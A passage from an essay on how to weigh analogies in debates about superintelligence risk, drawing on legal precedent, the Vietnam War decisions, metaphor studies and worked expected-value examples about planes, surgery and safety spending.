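Judges reason in a similar way. In 1932 Britain's highest court held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in her ginger beer. She had had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the ruling to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its faults. A lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger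 beer, but the courts based their decisions on whether the injured person had a chance to inspect the product.

Refusing to board Raskin's plane makes sense because the passenger is safe if she stays behind and has little to gain from the trip. If either is not true of AI, the analogy gives no reason to refuse AI, however similar the two are in other ways.

Stuart Russell and Todd Davies showed in the 1980s that an analogy is certain to be right if the two cases match on everything that determines the answer. Suppose a used car's value to a particular buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all six are then worth the same to him. A traveller who cares only about her expected years of life has a shorter list: her life expectancy if she refuses the risk, her life expectancy if all goes well, and the chance of death. She should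 give the same answer to any two gambles with the same three numbers, whether a pilot or a surgeon is in charge. She could also skip the comparison and put the numbers into the patient's formula. Most people care about more than this, including who else might die and whether they agreed to the risk, so their lists are longer.

Even when nobody knows the full list, an analogy can show that an idea is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect scientists had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. The resemblance to morphine justified the tests but could not have replaced them. In much the same way, analogies about how a superintelligence would behave, such as the conquest of Mexico, can justify investigating a prediction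 but not accepting it untested.

### Ways to answer an analogy

*Reasoning by multiple analogies* (Shelley, 1999) gives an example from public debate. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, Prince Philip argued against a handgun ban by asking whether anyone would ban cricket bats if a cricketer battered people to death in a school. Alison Crozier, whose daughter died in the shooting, answered that golf clubs are made for sport and guns are made to kill.

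Crozier pointed out a disanalogy between bats and handguns, a difference that weakens the conclusion. She was right that they differ, though their purpose may not be the main difference. A ban on bats would be absurd because it would save hardly any lives and would spoil a game. A ban on handguns could save more lives, because a person with a gun can kill many people before anyone stops him.

A critic can answer an analogy in other ways. One is to dispute the story about the familiar case, as historians do when someone blames timid bureaucrats for the end of China's voyages. Another is to keep the familiar case but change who stands for whom, as Miller does when he casts humanity as the Aztecs on the shore. A third is to offer a counter-analogy that leads to the opposite conclusion.

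Some analogies that seem opposed have compatible conclusions. Shelley also describes a doctor, Davidoff, who compared guns to seat belts. Patients thought it strange when doctors began asking about seat belts in the 1970s, but the question became part of good practice, and Davidoff thought doctors should ask about guns too. His analogy is compatible with the Prince's argument because he concluded only that doctors should give advice, which an opponent of a ban could accept.

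Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, classifies replies to an argument by how they affect the reason given. Suppose a friend says you must come to the cinema because you promised. You might deny the reason by answering that you only said "maybe". You might say that you promised under threat, so the promise doesn't count. Or you might say that another friend has had an accident and needs you at the hospital, which is a stronger reason even though the promise still counts.

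The replies to Raskin's plane analogy differ in the same ways. LeCun disputes the danger. A company head who says his rivals will launch anyway is claiming that the danger is not a reason to stop. Bostrom argues that ageing and disease outweigh the danger. Better evidence about the risk could refute LeCun without affecting the company head's argument.

Two analogies can also imply different burdens of proof. Price borrows a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas between emergency rooms, which treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be nothing, and courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI belongs with the emergency room, because wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would do so much harm. That is a sound argument for taking the risk seriously and investigating it, but a weaker one for a long halt, since a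 doctor needs more evidence to open a patient's chest than to order a blood test.

### Which past cases count?

If there are many familiar cases, we can get odds from them, but we have to choose which cases to count. The 19th-century logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people who moved to Madeira became less healthy, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who moved there got better. Both figures can be true, but they suggest opposite outcomes for John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is deciding whether to go. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

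To predict how John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, would fare in Madeira, it is natural to look up how other English people with the disease have fared there. The 20th-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A heart patient can often do this by asking for her surgeon's results with people of her age and condition. But each narrowing leaves fewer cases, and the narrowest class contains only John Smith, whose outcome is not yet known.

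Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so its risk has no direct precedent and has to be estimated from broader reference classes. AI belongs to the class of new technologies, none of which has killed everyone. It may also belong with the arrivals of a more capable group among a less capable one, which often went badly for the people already there. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first class suggests a 1% chance of catastrophe and the second suggests 30%. Someone who gives the first class 80% of the weight would put the chance at 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. With 95% of the weight on the first class, the chance is still about 2.5%, and most of it comes from the second class. It is therefore a mistake to use only the class that fits better, because the other can account for most of the risk.

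### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines a choice between analogies that had grave consequences. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers argued about three earlier events when they decided in 1965 to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a bigger war followed. In Korea in 1950, American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion, but China entered the war when they approached its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese communists had defeated the French.

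Khong read declassified papers and interviewed former officials to find out whether they had used these analogies only to justify a decision they had already made. He concluded that the analogies had shaped the decision itself. Officials used them in private to define the problem, judge the stakes and estimate the chances of success. The Korean War influenced them most. It led them to expect that intervention would work, but that attacking North Vietnam too hard might bring China into the war. Khong thinks this explains why they chose a gradual build-up over withdrawal or all-out war.

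George Ball, the under secretary of state, had already challenged the Korean analogy in a memorandum in October 1964. He wrote that South Vietnam lacked the stable government South Korea had had, and that it faced an insurgency rather than an army marching across a border. The United States had also had a United Nations mandate and many allies in Korea. These differences were relevant because a working government and an enemy that troops could push back over a border were much of the reason the Korean intervention had succeeded.

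Ball thought the French defeat was the better guide, since France had lost with about 250,000 experienced soldiers still in the field. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied in June 1965 that France had been a colonial power, out of tune with Vietnamese nationalism and deeply divided at home. These differences were real, but the Americans faced much the same opponents who had beaten the French. Those opponents could choose when to fight and were willing to accept heavy losses for years.

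The United States eventually had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam. It withdrew in 1973, and South Vietnam fell two years later. The outcome alone doesn't prove that Ball reasoned better, just as finding America doesn't prove that Columbus did. But before anyone knew how the war would end, Ball had compared the features that mattered.

Khong found that officials kept using the Korean analogy despite Ball's list. Several of them, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, had served in government during the Korean War. People tend to use the comparison that comes to mind first. Shelley points out, for example, that Prince Philip was talking to a sports reporter when he thought of cricket bats.

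### Can a metaphor change someone's mind?

In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published experiments in which people read a short report on crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it, but both groups saw the same statistics. Those who read about the beast were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to suggest catching and punishing criminals, while those who read about the virus were more likely to suggest dealing with the causes of crime. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

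Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in four experiments, published in 2014, and added a version of the report with no metaphor. They found no difference in effect between the beast and virus metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in new experiments, and argued in 2015 that public opinion about crime had changed since their first study. The effect is probably real in some conditions, but smaller and less dependable than the first results suggested.

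In a 2025 paper, Myra Cheng and colleagues examined about 12,000 metaphors for AI that they had collected from Americans over a year. People compared AI to tools, friends and thieves, among other things. Those whose metaphors made AI seem warmer and more competent tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it. But people may choose a friendly metaphor because they already trust AI, so this doesn't show that the metaphor creates the trust. The study also concerned the AI people use today, so we can't infer from it whether hearing about a plane or an operation changes how someone judges superintelligence.

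### The case against analogies

In a 2024 essay, *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett accepts that analogies can help to explain an idea. But he objects when people treat them as arguments, which he says gives the false impression that somebody has a specific and credible model of how AI will behave. For instance, he objects to comparing AI with invading aliens because developers train AI on human data and shape it for human purposes.

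This is a serious objection to analogies that predict what AI will do. These analogies can predict very well when people know which features matter. Naval engineers tow small models to learn how a ship will move through water, and they know that a model one-sixteenth as long must travel at a quarter of the ship's speed to make the same pattern of waves. Nobody has a similar rule for predicting how a superintelligence will behave from how today's AI behaves.

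Barnett's objection is weaker against the plane and operation analogies, which are mainly about how to choose once the risk is known. A person can learn from the heart patient that a high risk is sometimes worth taking without learning how high the risk from AI is.

Matthijs Maas reviewed more than 50 analogies for AI in a 2023 report for the Legal Priorities Project. He too worries about careless analogies, but he doesn't think policymakers can avoid analogies altogether. Legislators and judges have to decide which existing rules apply to a new technology, often by asking what the technology is like. He would rather people chose their analogies deliberately and reviewed them as the technology changes.

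Even if we avoided analogies altogether, we wouldn't have plain facts to rely on, because any estimate of the danger from something that hasn't been built yet has to draw on what we know about existing things.

### A procedure

The theory suggests five steps for choosing between analogies.

1. State exactly what each analogy concludes. The plane supports "don't board this plane today", which is compatible with flying once the engineers have fixed it.
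2. Name the features that lead to that conclusion in the familiar case.
3. Check whether AI has those features. The person who dislikes the analogy should help with this, because its supporter will tend to overlook differences.
4. Where AI differs, alter the familiar case to match and ask whether the verdict survives.
5. Replace the analogy with estimates of the risk, the prize and the cost of waiting. Where an estimate is little more than a guess, find out how far it would have to move to change the answer.

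Price applies the third step to his own example, the shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had designed the seals themselves, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence yet, so warnings about AI are less authoritative. But NASA and its supplier already had people responsible for weighing such warnings, and Price wrote in 2023 that AI had no comparable institutions. AI could also kill far more people. Both differences make it more important to heed the warnings about AI.

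The table below applies the third step to all five analogies. It uses Raskin's version of the plane analogy, in which the plane's engineers estimate the odds of a crash.

| | Plane | Insurance | Surgery | Voyage | Past technology | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | Almost none | A small chance of fire | Death within months or years | Ordinary life ashore | Life without the technology | Ageing for each person, a much smaller risk for humanity |
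| Prize | A trip | The premium saved | More and better years | Wealth and knowledge | Comfort, wealth, health | Perhaps very long lives |
| Size of loss | Everyone aboard | A house | One life | A ship and its crew | Up to millions of lives | Everyone, and all later generations |
| Source of the odds | Engineers' opinions | Many past fires | Earlier patients | A few earlier voyages | Tests and experience | Expert opinion and argument |
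| Consent | Each passenger | The owner | The patient | Most of the crew, but nobody on the far shore | Users, but not everyone exposed | Almost nobody |
| Room to wait | Another flight | None once the fire starts | Some, while the disease advances | Years | Years | Perhaps years, if rivals wait too |
| Chance to repeat | Yes, with other planes | Yes, in a new house | For the surgeon, not the patient | For the backer, not the drowned | Usually | None if everyone dies |

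The rows that matter depend on the question, so adding up the matches in each column would repeat Mill's mistake. If the question is whether a launch would be good for a particular person, the baseline risk and the prize matter most, and surgery fits better than the plane as long as superintelligence could cure ageing. If the question is whether a company may impose the risk on everyone else, consent and the size of the loss matter most, and surgery is a poor guide because the patient chooses only for herself.

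The plane analogy fits AI best in where the odds come from. Makers of real airliners can test thousands of parts and calculate how often each will fail, but AI developers can't yet analyze a large model part by part in this way. No analogy in the table matches AI in the size of the possible loss.

### A doubtful plane to the only hospital

The fourth step is to alter the cases. Suppose the passengers on Raskin's plane all have a fatal disease, and the plane is flying to the only hospital that can treat them. Each has 2 years to live, or 10 if she reaches the hospital and the treatment works. The plane has a 10% chance of crashing.

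If the treatment always works, a passenger who boards can expect 0.9 × 10, or 9 years. She should board, even though the plane is as dangerous as the one Holt refused. Suppose instead that the hospital cures only one patient in ten and the rest still have their 2 years. She can then expect about 2.5 years if she boards, which is slightly better than staying. She should refuse only if the chance of a cure is below about 3%.

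Even dying passengers may want the plane repaired before they fly. Suppose the repair would halve the risk of a crash, and the treatment always works. Waiting a month for the repair would raise a passenger's expected life from 9 years to about 9.2, even though she might die in that month. Waiting three months would lower it to about 8.6. She should wait if the repair takes less than about seven weeks.

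Suppose only 10 of the 100 people aboard are ill, and the other 90 are healthy relatives with 40 years left to live. If they all fly, the patients gain 70 expected years in total, but the relatives lose 360. The flight breaks even only if the hospital can also add about 3.6 years to each relative's life.

Whether most people are patients or relatives on this plane depends on what AI can treat. A healthy 30-year-old is a patient if AI can end ageing, though one with a long time left. If it can cure only particular diseases, she is a relative who was put on the plane without her consent.

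### One operation on everybody at once

Next, suppose a surgeon has invented an operation that would end ageing and raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. There is a 20% chance that she has made a mistake and the operation kills everyone who has it. She offers to operate on all of humanity on the same day.

A patient who cares only about her own years will accept the operation, because the number of other patients doesn't change her odds. She can expect 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. But any hospital would insist on operating on volunteers first. With 1,000 volunteers, the expected number of deaths from the operation falls from 1.6 billion to 200, because nobody else would have it if the volunteers died. About 62 million people would die of ordinary causes during a year-long trial.

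Under the patient's formula, waiting for the trial's result lowers her life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,100, given Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%. If the volunteers die, the trial saves her only the 40 years she would have had without surgery, and while she waits she might die and miss 1,400. Anyone who thinks the trial is obviously right must therefore care about something besides her own expected years, such as the other patients or the survival of humanity.

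The formula does favour the trial if the surgeon can learn from a failure. Suppose she can correct the mistake if the volunteers die, then try again with another year-long trial and the same 80% chance of success. The patient's life expectancy then rises to about 1,310 years, so much of the value of a trial comes from the chance to repeat it.

AI developers can't run a trial like this, because a superintelligence launched for 1,000 volunteers would endanger everyone else too. Tests in confinement are a weaker substitute. So when surgery is altered to fit AI, a selfish patient would still reach the same verdict, but would lack the record of earlier patients that is a large part of why people trust surgeons.

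### Paying for a better surgeon

The surgery and insurance analogies can be compatible, even though one supports taking a risk and the other supports paying to avoid one. A patient who needs an operation still has a strong reason to pay for a good surgeon. Bostrom himself says her decision depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

Suppose a patient has 2 years left without the operation and 10 if it succeeds. The nearest surgeon loses 40% of patients like her, and a better one loses 20%. She can expect 6 years with the first and 8 with the second. If she values a year of life at $250,000, as Americans seem to, the better surgeon is worth up to $500,000 more to her.

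The more people stand to gain from a successful launch, the more valuable safety becomes. If success gives people 1,400 years, each percentage point off the probability of catastrophe adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy. If it gives them only the 40 years they would have had anyway, each point adds about five months. So an accelerationist who believes Bostrom's figures should value safety 35 times as much as someone who expects no extra life from AI. Discounting future years narrows the gap, and at a 3% discount rate he should value it less than twice as much.

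The two analogies conflict only when the premium is time instead of money. A patient can't wait forever for a better surgeon, and a permanent halt to AI would leave everyone with the disease, which here is ageing. The surgery argument is therefore a reason to oppose a permanent halt, at least while no other treatment for ageing is in sight, but not to oppose spending on safety or a delay that lowers the risk enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime.
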